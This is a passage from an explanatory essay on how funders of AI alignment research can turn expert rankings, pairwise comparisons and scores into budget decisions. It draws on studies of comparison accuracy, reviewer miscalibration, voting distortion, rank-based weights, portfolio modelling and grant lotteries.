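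In *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, about a later round with $350,000 to distribute, the organisers explain that they considered dropping the multiples but kept them to avoid spreading the money too evenly and rewarding teams that split one project into several. That is a reason to want unequal shares, but it doesn't show that jurors know how unequal the shares should be.

### How opposed answers shrink a ratio

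Combining opposed answers shrinks the ratio even if nobody exaggerates, so the gap between 5 and 1.8 doesn't measure exaggeration alone. In the contest to predict the jurors' answers, a prediction's score depended on the squared difference between the logarithms of the predicted and stated ratios, as a contestant explains in *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*. The single ratio that minimises these errors is the geometric mean of the jurors' ratios. If one juror answers "A is 5 times as valuable" and another answers "B is 5 times as valuable", the fitted ratio is 1.

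Suppose that every juror answers 5 but they disagree about the direction:

| Jurors who favour A | Jurors who favour B | Fitted ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 5.0 |
| 90% | 10% | 3.6 |
| 72% | 28% | 2.0 |
| 60% | 40% | 1.4 |

Niemerg's figure of 40% could mean that 40% of the jurors oppose the majority, as in the last row, or that two jurors picked at random would disagree 40% of the time, as in the row above it. The fitted ratio of 1.8 lies between the results in those two rows. The trial used a somewhat different formula that limits the effect of extreme answers, but opposed answers still offset each other under it. Disagreement about direction could therefore account for the whole gap.

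The jurors may still have exaggerated. If A really is 1.8 times as valuable as B, everyone who answered 5 was wrong, whichever project they chose. But the jurors may also have wanted different things from Ethereum, and then a 5 for A and a 5 for B could both be honest and accurate. The fitted ratio of 1.8 would then be a compromise that matches no juror's view. An alignment funder who sees a small fitted ratio between two agendas should check whether the experts think the agendas are nearly equal or are split into two camps.

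Niemerg's new software lets jurors skip comparisons and shows them a summary of each project. It also shows a multiple suggested by an AI model, to give jurors a sense of a reasonable answer. This may well prevent another answer of 999. But if jurors' multiples then agree more closely, that could be because they all saw the same kind of suggestion. A funder who wants independent evidence should record each expert's number before showing them anyone else's, including a model's.

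People who edit a suggested number can still add information. In another part of the new software, maintainers of a project saw a list of the software it depends on, with weights filled in by AI, and typically corrected about four to seven entries. One maintainer argued for giving a dependency significantly more weight because of upcoming work that wasn't in the AI's information. A correction with a reason like that is easier to trust than a multiple that someone produces without a suggested number to start from.

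### Tests with known answers

When researchers know the right answers, they can check whether scores or comparisons are more accurate. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, set seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. For each task, they randomly assigned 100 people to give numbers or to compare pairs. In one task, one group estimated the distance between two cities, and the other chose which of two pairs of cities was farther apart.

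The researchers then turned the numbers into comparisons, by checking which of two consecutive answers was larger, and counted the errors:

| Task | Error from comparisons | Error from numbers | Time for comparisons | Time for numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Estimating the areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Counting spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
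| Estimating ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Estimating distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Identifying the pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Rating the relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

People made fewer errors in every task when they compared items than when they gave numbers, and giving numbers took 1.4 to 3.6 times as long. Taglines and search results have no correct order, so for those two tasks "error" means how often people disagreed.

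The experiment shows that people's numbers can leave out information that their comparisons contain, even though anyone can sort numbers into an order. People apparently don't compare two things by first putting a number on each. The distance task is the clearest case. Sorting people's estimates gave the wrong order 46% of the time, almost as often as guessing would, while people who compared the distances directly were wrong only 17% of the time. An alignment expert may similarly have a fair idea of which agenda is better but no feeling for the units in which to express its value.

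Fewer errors per answer don't settle the matter, because each comparison also contains less information than a number. Shah and colleagues worked out when comparisons give better estimates of the items' values overall. Suppose there are *d* items and *n* answers, so that people score each item *n*/*d* times, and that the error of a single score has a standard deviation of σ_c. The average squared error per item is then

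*d*σ_c² / *n*

For comparisons, they assumed that people judge the difference between two items with a random error of standard deviation σ_o and report only which item seems better. If *n* is large enough, the best method's average squared error is at most

(5/κ²) × *d*σ_o² / *n*

where κ is a number no larger than 1/4 that gets smaller when the items are far apart compared with the error. Both formulas contain *d*/*n*, which cancels out. Comparisons are therefore sure to win if 5σ_o²/κ² is smaller than σ_c², regardless of how many items or answers there are.

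As a practical threshold, this is very cautious. Even with κ at its maximum of 1/4, the error in scores has to be about nine times the error in comparisons before the formula guarantees that comparisons are better. In practice, comparisons can be better even when the difference in error is much smaller. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, confirmed that the choice depends on the errors in individual answers, not on the size of the survey. A funder can't make up for choosing the wrong kind of question by shortening the list of agendas, but a small pilot can show which kind is better.

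The 2014 study also compared the two methods using the answers of five people from each group. It measured the errors in the estimated values, where lower is better, and how well the estimated order matched the true one, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation:

| Task | Error in values, comparisons | Error in values, numbers | Match with true order, comparisons | Match with true order, numbers |
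|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 0.358 | 0.350 | 0.277 | 0.129 |
| Distance | 0.168 | 0.330 | 0.547 | 0.085 |
| Pitch | 0.444 | 0.508 | 0.513 | 0.304 |

Comparisons recovered the order better than numbers did in all three tasks. They also recovered the values better for distance and pitch. Numbers recovered the values slightly better for spelling, where the errors in the two kinds of answer had been similar, but this difference is tiny compared with the variation in results between groups of five.

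As in the Bradley-Terry model, the distances between items come from how consistently people prefer one to the other. But the researchers had to supply the scale by stretching both sets of estimates so that the lowest and highest values matched the true ones. Nobody can do that for research agendas, because their true values are unknown. Experts may also disagree about agendas because they hold different theories or values, and that kind of disagreement doesn't indicate how close the agendas are.

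The tasks took minutes and most needed no special knowledge, so they show little about experts who have spent years on a subject. Shah and colleagues recommend trying both kinds of question on a few cases with known answers. An alignment funder could do this with repeated experiments, asking half the experts how large an effect each repetition found and the other half which of two repetitions found the larger effect.

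### What scores add when raters use the scale differently

Scores from different people are hard to compare because each rater uses the scale differently, a problem called miscalibration. In the simplest case, one reviewer scores everything a point higher than another, which an organiser can correct by subtracting each reviewer's average. But miscalibration can be much less regular. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, imagine a reviewer whose 0.2 means the same as a colleague's 0.1 and whose 0.3 means the same as the colleague's 0.9. Adding or subtracting the same number of points would not correct both scores. John Langford, who ran the programme of the 2012 ICML conference, tried adjusting for differences between reviewers and found it "significantly harmful".

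Wang and Shah proved that raters' scores can contain useful information beyond their order, even if nobody knows how the raters use the scale. Many researchers had believed that only the order was worth keeping in that case. Nihar Shah also co-wrote the experiments on Mechanical Turk.

Take two items and two reviewers, each of whom scores one item chosen at random. Since neither reviewer sees both items, their rankings contain no information, and a funder who uses only rankings has to guess. Choosing the item with the higher score isn't reliably better than guessing, because one reviewer may give higher scores to everything. Wang and Shah instead choose the higher-scoring item with a probability that grows with the gap *x* between the scores:

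(1 + *w*(*x*)) / 2, where for example *w*(*x*) = *x* / (1 + *x*)

Suppose a generous reviewer would give the worse item 0.6 and the better one 0.9, and a harsh reviewer would give them 0.1 and 0.3. There are two equally likely ways to assign the items:

| The generous reviewer sees | Score of the better item | Score of the worse item | Gap | Chance of choosing the better item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
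| The better item | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 72.2% |
| The worse item | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 38.5% |

In the first case the higher score belongs to the better item, so the chance of choosing correctly is (1 + 0.8/1.8)/2, or 72.2%. In the second case it belongs to the worse item, and the chance is (1 − 0.3/1.3)/2, or 38.5%. The average is 55.3%, compared with 50% for a random guess.

The method works because the generous reviewer's higher scores add to the real difference between the items when that reviewer scores the better item, and partly cancel it when that reviewer scores the worse one. The gap between the scores is therefore always larger when the higher score is right, and the method is more likely to choose the higher-scored item when the gap is larger. This works without identifying the generous reviewer. The choice has to be partly random, since Wang and Shah also proved that no rule without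 chance can beat guessing for every possible pair of reviewers. Choosing the item with the higher average or median score also fails to beat guessing in every case, however many reviewers there are.

But the gain is only 5.3 percentage points in this example, and it can be arbitrarily close to zero. If the generous reviewer would give the two items 0.80 and 0.82 and the harsh one would give them 0.10 and 0.12, the method is right only 50.3% of the time. Either reviewer would always order the items correctly if they saw both. A funder who can get a direct comparison should therefore get one before trying to extract information from incomparable scores.

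Wang and Shah extended the result to longer lists in which each reviewer scores a random pair of items. Their method keeps every order that the reviewers' comparisons establish, and uses scores only to order some neighbouring items that the comparisons leave open. It is more likely to find the complete true order than any method that uses rankings alone. In their simulations, the advantage shrank as the list got longer.

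The theorem depends on several assumptions that a panel of alignment experts wouldn't meet exactly. Each reviewer's score has to rise whenever an item's true value rises, so all reviewers must agree on the true order and differ only in how they use the scale. (The result for two items still holds when the scores contain random errors.) But alignment experts disagree about the order itself, and most reviewers on the grant panels that Pearce and Erosheva studied gave rankings that contradicted their own scores.

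The organisers also have to assign the items at random. If the generous reviewer always chose the worse item, the method would be right only 38.5% of the time, worse than a coin toss. In the 2025 survey by O'Brien and colleagues, experts chose their own categories, so the theorem doesn't show that scores from different categories can be compared.

A method designed to withstand the strangest raters is less accurate than simply comparing scores when the raters are well calibrated. Wang and Shah simulated two reviewers who both reported an item's true value. Choosing the higher score is always right in that case, but their method was right only a little over 60% of the time. When one of the reviewers added a full point to every score, their method was right about 55% of the time, against 50% for choosing the higher score. A funder with good reason to think that experts use the scale in similar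 ways would do better to trust the scores directly.

The theorem is consistent with the experiments on Mechanical Turk, which found that people in a hurry order items worse when they score them than when they compare them. Wang and Shah assume that scoring and comparing give the same order, and they limit their claim to settings such as peer review, where people spend substantial time on each item. Under that assumption, scores can only add information to a ranking. Alignment experts who read several proposals carefully are closer to this setting than people who hurry through a survey of 105 research areas.

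### Which numbers have earned trust

The expert numbers that have proved most reliable are forecasts of events that someone later checks, made by experts whose earlier forecasts were accurate. Cooke's method relies on such a record of accuracy. None of the experiments on research value or software had one, so they show at most that people agree.

Careful reviewers' scores can help to order options that no reviewer compared directly, particularly if the funder assigns options to reviewers at random. But the scores shouldn't overrule a direct comparison by someone who knows both options.

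Multiples such as "three times as valuable" are trustworthy only when they are large and supported by more than one person or method. Suppose an alignment expert makes errors as large as those Moss found in most of Sempere's participants. If this expert says evaluations are 3 times as valuable as oversight, a 95% range for the ratio runs from about 0.5 to 17, and there is roughly a 10% chance that oversight is better. If the expert says 100 times, the range runs from about 18 to 550. That answer would be a poor guide to how much funding each agenda should get, but strong evidence that the expert sees a big difference between them.

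If the errors are independent, averaging about 6 comparisons would narrow the range to a factor of 2 in each direction, and averaging about 18 would narrow it to a factor of 1.5. Asking one expert 18 times would mostly reduce errors from that person's carelessness. It wouldn't correct a mistaken belief about oversight, or one that the whole panel shares.

The size of the error also depends on which pairs the experts compare. If they put ten agendas in a row and compare each only with the next, the ratio between the first and the last depends on nine comparisons, and errors like those in Sempere's data would typically put it off by a factor of about 14. If they compare every agenda with the same reference agenda instead, any two are at most two comparisons apart, and the typical error is a factor of 3.4. Shah and colleagues' 2015 paper shows that the same designs work well or badly when people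 say only which option is better. One of the worst has two groups of options, with many comparisons inside each group and a single comparison between them. Alignment experts who compare agendas only within their own specialities would produce a very similar design.

A funder can also test whether a panel's multiples are useful. Gasquez (2025), in *Weight Allocation Mechanism Evals*, proposes judging a set of weights by how well it agrees with jurors' choices between pairs, and checking that it beats a simple baseline, such as weights one expert writes down in ten minutes. To apply this to multiples, the funder would set aside a fifth of the panel's comparisons and use the rest to estimate the agendas' values twice, once with the multiples and once with only the direction of each answer. It would then check which estimates better predict the choices it set aside. If the multiples don't improve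 the predictions, the funder has little reason to keep asking for them.

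## Which funding decisions need more than an order

Even accurate multiples are no use to a funder who would make the same decision without them. Four common decisions call for different information from experts:

| Decision | What the funder needs to know |
|---|---|
| Which three of ten £1 million proposals to fund | Which proposals belong above the cutoff |
| How to divide £10 million among agendas | What the next pound would achieve in each agenda, at each level of funding |
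| Whether to fund an agenda at all | Whether it is worth more than the best other use of the money |
| Whether to study the options before deciding | How much better the decision could become |

When grants are the same size, an order is enough to choose which proposals to fund, and only the part near the cutoff matters. If there is money for three grants and experts agree on the top three proposals, they don't need to agree on which of them is best. But the order doesn't show whether funding the fourth-best proposal instead of the third would lose almost nothing or most of the value of a grant.

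### Dividing a budget between two agendas

Most research has diminishing returns, meaning each extra pound achieves less than the one before. In a simple model, results grow with the square root of the money spent, so an agenda needs four times the money to achieve twice as much. Suppose £*x* spent on evaluations achieves *a*√*x*, and £*y* spent on learning theory achieves *b*√*y*.

The marginal return, which is the value of the next pound, is *a*/(2√*x*) for evaluations and *b*/(2√*y*) for learning theory. At the best split these are equal, since otherwise the funder could gain by moving a pound from one agenda to the other. Setting them equal gives

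*x* / *y* = *a*² / *b*²

The best split is 1.21 to 1 (about 55:45) if *a* is 1.1 times *b*, and 100 to 1 (about 99:1) if *a* is 10 times *b*. The experts' ranking is the same in both cases, so the funder can't work out the best split from it.

It can still get the funder close. If evaluations receive a share *s* of the budget, the funder achieves this fraction of the best possible result:

(*a*√*s* + *b*√(1 − *s*)) / √(*a*² + *b*²)

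For any given *s*, the fraction is 1 when *s* happens to be the best split, and it falls as the true ratio of *a* to *b* moves away in either direction. If the funder knows only that *a* is at least as large as *b*, the worst case must therefore be one of the two extremes:

- If learning theory is worthless (*b* = 0), the fraction is √*s*.
- If the agendas are equally good (*a* = *b*), the fraction is (√*s* + √(1 − *s*)) / √2.

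Raising *s* above one half improves the result at one extreme and worsens it at the other. The best guarantee is 92.4%, which comes from making the two fractions equal at *s* = (2 + √2)/4, or about 85%. A funder who doesn't know which agenda is better has to allow for either one being worthless, so the best guarantee falls to 70.7%, from an even split.

| True ratio of *a* to *b* | Best split | 85:15 achieves | Even split achieves | Everything on evaluations achieves |
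|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50:50 | 92.4% | 100% | 70.7% |
| 1.1 | 55:45 | 94.1% | 99.9% | 74.0% |
| 2 | 80:20 | 99.7% | 94.9% | 89.4% |
| 10 | 99:1 | 95.7% | 77.4% | 99.5% |
| Learning theory worthless | 100:0 | 92.4% | 70.7% | 100% |

A noisy estimate can be less useful than a reliable ranking. An expert about as error-prone as most of Sempere's participants might say that evaluations are 3 times as valuable, with a 95% range from 0.5 to 17. The split with the best worst case over that range is about 70:30, and it guarantees only 86.6%. This comparison slightly overstates the ranking's advantage, since experts can get the order wrong too. A funder who isn't sure of the order should move from 85:15 towards an even split.

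The same reasoning works for longer lists. With four agendas in a known order, the safest shares are about 74%, 13%, 8% and 5%, which guarantee 86% of the best result, compared with 50% for an even split. With 76 agendas, the number O'Brien and colleagues ranked, a correct order would still guarantee about 69%, while an even split would guarantee 11%.

### Constant returns, unequal costs and possible harm

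If returns are constant, so that the last pound achieves as much as the first, the whole budget should go to the better agenda, and the funder needs only an order. A funder without the order can still guarantee at least half the best result by splitting the budget evenly.

Returns on real agendas probably fall between constant and square-root. If results grow with the 0.8th power of spending, the best split for agendas that differ by a factor of 1.1 is 62:38, compared with 55:45 under square-root returns. The funder needs to know the shape of the returns as well as the ratio, which is why the S-process collects whole curves. Some work also has a minimum scale. If learning theory needs a £2 million team before it produces anything, a 15% share of a £10 million budget is wasted.

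When projects differ in cost, a ranking by value may not settle even a simple choice between them. Suppose a funder has £3 million and the experts rank one £3 million project above each of three £1 million projects. If the large project is worth 10 and the small ones are worth 6, 5 and 4, the funder should choose the small ones, which are worth 15 together. If the small ones are worth 3, 2 and 1, the funder should choose the large one.

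The funder could instead ask for a ranking by value for money and go down the list until the money runs out. According to *Portfolio Decision Analysis for Robust Project Selection and Resource Allocation* (Liesiö, 2008), many prioritisation methods do this, but it doesn't extend to projects that affect each other or need several scarce resources, such as money and staff. It can also fail with a single budget. With £10 million, the funder would choose a £6 million project worth 7 before two £5 million projects worth 5 each, because it offers better value for money. The remaining £4 million couldn't fund either of the other two, which together would have been worth 10.

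The guarantee fails if an agenda might do harm, because *b* can be negative when an agenda speeds up dangerous capabilities. When *a* is 1 and *b* is −3, the 85:15 split does more harm than good, even though the experts ranked the agendas correctly. Both agendas could also be harmful, and the ranking would look the same. To address this without asking experts for numbers, a funder can add "keep the money for next year" to the list they rank. An agenda ranked below that option shouldn't get a grant.

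### When more study is worth paying for

A study is worth funding only if its result could change the decision. Even then, the funder needs to know how large the gain might be, which an order alone can't show. In the square-root model, total results grow with the square root of the budget, so getting 92.4% of the best result is equivalent to spending 85.4% of the budget perfectly (0.924² ≈ 0.854). Learning the exact ratio is therefore worth at most £1.46 million to a funder who has £10 million and already knows the order.

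The study will usually be worth much less. If evaluations turn out to be twice as good, the 85:15 split is already nearly perfect, and learning the ratio is worth about £50,000. A funder who doesn't know the order could gain more by learning it, up to £5 million. It makes sense to spend on getting the order right before refining the ratio.

### The most a ranking can lose

Computer scientists have studied a similar problem in elections, where voters rank candidates but the designer of the voting rule wants to maximise total value to everyone. In 2006 Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein defined distortion as the largest possible ratio, across all values that fit the rankings, between the total value of the best candidate and that of the candidate chosen from the rankings alone.

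*Distortion in Social Choice Problems*, a survey by Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2021), starts with an example in which half the voters prefer option *a*, half prefer option *b*, and the voting rule picks *a*. But *a*'s supporters might be almost indifferent, valuing each option at about ½, while *b*'s supporters value *b* at 1 and *a* at 0. Option *b* would then be worth about three times as much in total as *a*, a difference the rankings don't show.

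With *m* options, the results depend on what the designer assumes about the hidden values:

| Assumption | Rule | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Each voter's values add up to 1 | Borda count | No upper limit |
| | Plurality (most first places) | Grows like *m*², the best possible without chance |
| | Best rule that uses chance | Grows like √*m* |
| Each voter prefers options closer to their own position | Copeland (most head-to-head wins) | 5 |
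| | Best rule without chance | 3 |

*Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) restates these as the current bounds. When preferences depend on distance, a rule that uses chance can achieve a distortion slightly below 3, and *Draw, Then Draw* (2026) cites one that achieves 2.753.

With *n* voters and *m* options, the plurality winner has at least *n*/*m* first places. Each voter's values add up to 1, so their favourite is worth at least 1/*m* to them, and the winner is worth at least *n*/*m*² in total. No option can be worth more than *n*, so the best option is worth at most *m*² times as much as the winner. That limit is 16 for four agendas and 5,776 for 76.

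*Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (2022) points out that without the assumption that values add up to 1, or some similar restriction, a few voters may care enormously and the rest not at all. Rankings then reveal little about total welfare.

A funder can calculate the largest possible loss for the rankings it has received, which is often much smaller than the general bound. *Computational Aspects of Distortion* (2026) proves that the worst case always occurs when each voter values their top few options equally and the rest at zero. Suppose experts 1 to 3 on the hypothetical panel of five put learning theory last. If the funder picks evaluations, the worst case is that experts 4 and 5 value only learning theory while the other three value all four agendas equally. Learning theory is then worth 2.75 and evaluations 0.75, a ratio of 3.7. If the funder picks learning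 theory instead, the worst ratio is 7. Evaluations are the safer choice, but the loss could still be large.

Noise in people's rankings can, oddly, reduce distortion. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, assume that rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model, so vote margins reveal something about how strongly people prefer one option to another. A number β measures how reliable the voters are. With β at 5, a voter puts the better of two options first 62% of the time if the gap in value is a tenth of the scale. The distortion of both the Borda count and Copeland's rule is at most

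β(1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

however many options there are, or about 5.1 when β is 5. But this holds for a very large electorate. Five experts can't produce margins fine enough to show how strongly they feel.

### A few numerical questions

A funder doesn't have to choose between asking for every number and asking for none. Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues (2019), in *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain*, start with complete rankings and add a few numerical questions for each voter. The simplest method asks for the values of each voter's top λ options and picks the option with the highest total among the answers. Its distortion is at most

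1 + (*m* − 1) / λ

For 76 options, one question per person reduces the limit from 5,776 to 76, and ten questions reduce it to 8.5.

A cleverer method searches each person's ranking for the last option worth at least some fraction, say a quarter, of their favourite. It repeatedly asks about the middle of the remaining stretch, so it needs few questions even for a long list. It then counts every option down to that point as worth a quarter of the favourite. For *m* options, the number of questions grows like log *m* and the distortion grows like √*m*. Using several fractions takes about log² *m* questions and keeps the distortion below a fixed limit however long the list is. *Draw, Then Draw* describes later work by Ebadian and Shah that needs fewer questions. With two per voter, distortion grows like the square root of the number of options or voters, whichever is smaller, and with three it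 grows like the cube root.

These formulas leave out constant factors, which matter for short lists. For 76 options, log² *m* is about 39 (in base 2), so an expert might as well value the whole list. For four agendas, a funder could ask for all four values.

The questions can also be easier than "what is this worth?". Amanatidis and colleagues get a fixed limit from yes-or-no questions such as "is this at least twice as good as that?", assuming that values add up to 1. Their results for direct questions about value also hold for rough answers if every answer is within some fixed factor of the truth. Alignment experts whose answers can be wrong by a factor of thousands wouldn't usefully meet that condition.

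### Why experts are not quite voters

Distortion measures a loss to stakeholders. An enormous benefit to one voter is real and belongs in the total, even if four other voters don't share it. But if one expert thinks an agenda is enormously valuable and four think it is worthless, at least one of them is wrong, and adding up their opinions doesn't measure anyone's benefit.

The distortion bounds still apply if a funder trusts the average of its experts' private estimates enough to maximise it. They then limit how far a choice based on rankings can fall short, on that average, of the choice with the highest average estimate. Because the whole panel may be mistaken, the bounds don't limit how far either choice falls short of the option that is actually best.

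The assumption that each person's values add up to 1 is also harder to defend for experts giving evidence than for voters. It keeps one voter from counting for more than another, but it gives an expert who considers every agenda nearly worthless the same total as one who considers them all excellent, which hides a difference the funder would want to know about.

In another respect, distortion is too pessimistic a measure for witnesses. The factor of 3 in the two-option example doesn't shrink as more people vote, because half the voters could be nearly indifferent and half passionate in an electorate of any size. But independent witnesses all estimate the same fact, and their combined ranking becomes more reliable as their number grows.

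### Turning ranks into weights

A funder who has only a ranking but needs numbers can use a formula to produce them. The best known gives rank-order centroid weights. For *n* items, the item in place *j* gets

*w*ⱼ = (1/*j* + 1/(*j* + 1) + … + 1/*n*) / *n*

For four items, the weights are about 52%, 27%, 15% and 6%. Decision analysts designed the formula to weight criteria, such as importance and tractability, when someone can only rank them.

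The formula implicitly assumes that every set of weights consistent with the ranking is equally likely, and the centroid is the average of those sets. Someone who knows that the top two criteria are nearly equal shouldn't use it. The weights also aren't budget shares. For two agendas, they are 75% and 25%. If a funder took that 3-to-1 ratio as the true ratio of *a* to *b* in the square-root model, the best budget split would be 90:10.

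*An Improved Rank Order Centroid Method (IROC) for Criteria Weight Estimation* (Hatefi, 2023) cites research in which these weights led to the same preferences as a full model in nearly 85% of cases. But simulations like Hatefi's favor the formula, because they draw the "true" weights from the same even distribution it assumes. Hatefi argues that the extreme sets of weights shouldn't count equally, and proposes a correction based on such simulations. For four criteria, it only lowers the top weight from 52.1% to 51.3%.

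Weights that people have actually stated are a fairer test. *An Empirical Comparison of Rank-Based Surrogate Weights in Additive Multiattribute Decision Analysis* compared eight formulas with a large sample of these weights, and centroid weights did relatively poorly. The sum reciprocal method, which gives flatter weights of about 44%, 27%, 18% and 11% for four items, matched most closely, so people apparently spread their weights more evenly than the centroid method does.

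*Decision Quality Using Ranked Attribute Weights* notes that the centroid formula extends to partial rankings. All five experts on the panel put evaluations above oversight and oversight above interpretability. If the funder uses only that order and averages over the four possible places for learning theory, evaluations get 46%, learning theory 25%, oversight 21% and interpretability 8%. This method in effect treats missing information as a fairly favourable ranking, since learning theory gets the same share it would have if nobody had ranked anything, yet finishes ahead of oversight, which all five experts placed.

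### Projects that belong in every good portfolio

Robust portfolio modelling avoids inventing numbers for the gaps. Liesiö, Mild and Salo (2007), in *Preference Programming for Robust Portfolio Modeling and Project Selection*, developed it for choosing a set of projects when the information about their value is incomplete:

1. Record what the experts can say, such as "A is worth at least as much as B" or "C scores between 50 and 60". Keep every set of values that fits these statements.
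2. List the portfolios (sets of projects) that the budget allows.
3. Discard a portfolio if another is at least as good under all the remaining values and better under some.
4. Sort the projects. Core projects are in every surviving portfolio, exterior projects are in none, and borderline projects are in some.

With two equal grants and only the agreed order of three agendas, the six possible pairs reduce to evaluations with oversight and evaluations with learning theory. Evaluations are core because they appear in both pairs, interpretability is exterior because it appears in neither, and oversight and learning theory are borderline because each appears in one. Completing the panel's partial ranking in every possible way gives the same result. Liesiö explains that more information about core or exterior projects wouldn't settle any further choices.

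Unequal costs can make the method much less decisive. If the evaluations project costs £2 million, the others cost £1 million each and the budget is £2 million, three portfolios remain: evaluations alone, oversight with interpretability, and oversight with learning theory. No project is core or exterior. The funder would have to judge whether evaluations are worth more than two smaller projects together, which depends on how much each project is worth as well as how they rank.

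Liesiö reports that the method has been used to develop research agendas for the Finnish forestry industry and for an international programme on wood science.

Baker, Bosetti and Salo (2020), in *Robust Portfolio Decision Analysis*, applied a version of it to forecasts from experts who disagreed. Three research teams had separately asked experts how public spending would affect the cost of five low-carbon technologies. With a low, middle or high investment in each technology, there were 243 possible portfolios. The method ruled out all but 13, each of which included a high investment in electricity from biomass and at least a middle investment in nuclear power. The teams' forecasts led to the most disagreement about solar power and biofuels, so new studies of those two were the most likely to affect the decision.

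That application used full probability distributions and an economic model to calculate costs, and alignment funders have neither. The conclusions also depend on whose beliefs the funder includes. A project in the core stays there when the same experts give more precise information, but adding an expert with different views can remove it. If the experts disagree enough, every project is borderline.

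### Lotteries for close cases

Several science funders settle borderline cases by chance. The Health Research Council of New Zealand began doing so in 2013 and the Swiss National Science Foundation in 2019. The Swiss funder estimates a range for each proposal's quality and draws a provisional funding line. It funds proposals whose whole range is above the line, rejects those whose whole range is below it, and holds a lottery among the rest.

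Other trials support the idea that close decisions are partly arbitrary. *Could Distributed Peer Review Better Decide Grant Funding* (Benson Marshall, Butters and colleagues, 2025) reports that distributed review and a traditional panel led to different funding decisions, although both groups of reviewers weighted the criteria similarly. A lottery also saves panels from arguing over tiny differences, and lets researchers compare winners with losers to find out what the funding achieved.

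But an uncertain funder with a full probability model never needs a lottery, as Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025) prove in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty*. A lottery's expected value is an average over its possible selections, so at least one of those selections has an expected value at least as high. A lottery is easier to justify when the funder has no probabilities and wants protection against the worst case. With one grant and two proposals it can't rank, either choice may be wrong, while a coin toss guarantees a 50% chance of picking the better one. The paper's method, MERIT, needs only a partial order. It also never funds a proposal while rejecting one that is clearly better, which can happen when a funder draws at random from everything above a quality threshold.

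A lottery with sharp boundaries still has some of the arbitrariness it was meant to remove. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2026) found that, in data from the Swiss funder and two machine-learning conferences, changing one review by one point could change a proposal's chance of selection by more than 30 percentage points. The paper suggests letting the chance rise steadily with the score. In its example, the funder calculates the chance by doubling the score and subtracting 0.6, so a proposal with 0.4 has a 20% chance and one with 0.7 has an 80% chance. Proposals with results below 0 are rejected, and those with results above 1 are accepted. This method treats differences between scores as meaningful, so a funder who trusts only the order should prefer MERIT.

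Lotteries suit indivisible projects better than whole agendas. If two agendas are equally good and the returns from each grow with the square root of its funding, giving the whole budget to the winner of a coin toss achieves 71% of what an even split would.

### One reviewer's strong favourite

Averages tend to favour proposals that nobody dislikes. The National Academies' *Experimental Approaches to Improving Research Funding Programs* (2024) records a workshop speaker's suggestion to look for proposals on which reviewers disagree widely, or to give each panel member a "golden ticket" to fund one project on their own authority.

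The Danish Villum Foundation has used golden tickets in its Villum Experiment programme since 2017. According to CFA, a Danish research centre that studies the programme, reviewers work independently and don't know who the applicants are. Each can choose one application to support, whatever the others think.

A golden ticket can supply information that a short scoring scale can't express. Suppose all five reviewers think project A is worth 10 and give it a 3. One reviewer thinks project B is worth 100 and gives it a 5, the highest score, while the others think it is worth 1 and give it a 2. A has the higher average score, 3.0 to 2.6, but B has the higher average estimated value, 20.8 to 10. The ticket lets the enthusiastic reviewer show that this 5 is unusual without stating a number. That reviewer may still be wrong, since the most optimistic member of a panel is quite likely to be too optimistic.

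Timing affects how reviewers use the tickets. Feliciani (2026), in *Wildcard in the review panel*, notes that reviewers who choose before seeing others' opinions may waste a ticket on a project that would have won anyway. Those who choose after a discussion can avoid this, but may not dare to support a project their colleagues disliked. Feliciani suggests asking for a written reason, including why the reviewer expects the panel to reject the project.

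Nobody yet knows whether golden tickets lead to better research. Feliciani notes that few projects receive money only because of a ticket, so it will take many years to collect enough cases. Open Philanthropy (2023) listed whether to fund reviewers' favourites or consensus choices as an open question, and suggested randomly assigning proposals to different selection rules. An alignment funder could do that within a single call for proposals, but would have to wait for the projects' results.

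### A share of the budget for each expert

A funder can also give each expert a share of the money to spend. The S-process does this with curves, but the simplest version needs only each expert's first choice. With the panel of five, evaluations would get 60% of the budget and learning theory 40%.

This has the same average effect as picking one expert at random and funding their favourite, which is called random dictatorship. Anshelevich and colleagues report that when preferences depend on distance, the rule's distortion is 3 − 2/*n* with *n* voters, or 2.6 for a panel of five. That is slightly better than any rule that doesn't use chance can guarantee for electorates of every size. But under Alipour and Goyal's assumptions, its distortion grows in proportion to the number of options, because it ignores everything below first place. With this panel, oversight would get no funding, although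 all five experts rank it directly below evaluations.

Splitting the budget equally among experts protects an agenda with a few informed supporters, and it avoids the loss from a lottery when returns diminish. But it gives badly informed experts as much money as well-informed ones, and experts who don't coordinate may all fund the same agenda long after extra money there has stopped achieving much. The funder can reduce this overfunding by letting experts take turns allocating money, as in the S-process.

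## How interested experts and the list of options change the result

An expert who controls a share of the budget can use it to fund their own field. An expert who only fills in a survey has the same incentive but less influence over the funding. A funder can't easily avoid this conflict of interest, because the people who know an agenda best usually work on it.

For the 2025 survey, O'Brien and colleagues mainly invited researchers who had written about the areas on their list, so some respondents probably rated their own work. They asked everyone to rate only areas they knew, partly to make any such bias about equal across areas. But the bias would be equal only if insiders made up the same share of each area's raters. An insider who adds one point to their rating raises the average by 0.33 in an area with three raters and by 0.06 in one with sixteen. Because the survey was anonymous, nobody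 can check how often this happened. O'Brien and colleagues suggest asking future respondents for their areas of expertise, which would show whether insiders rate an area higher than experts in neighbouring areas do.

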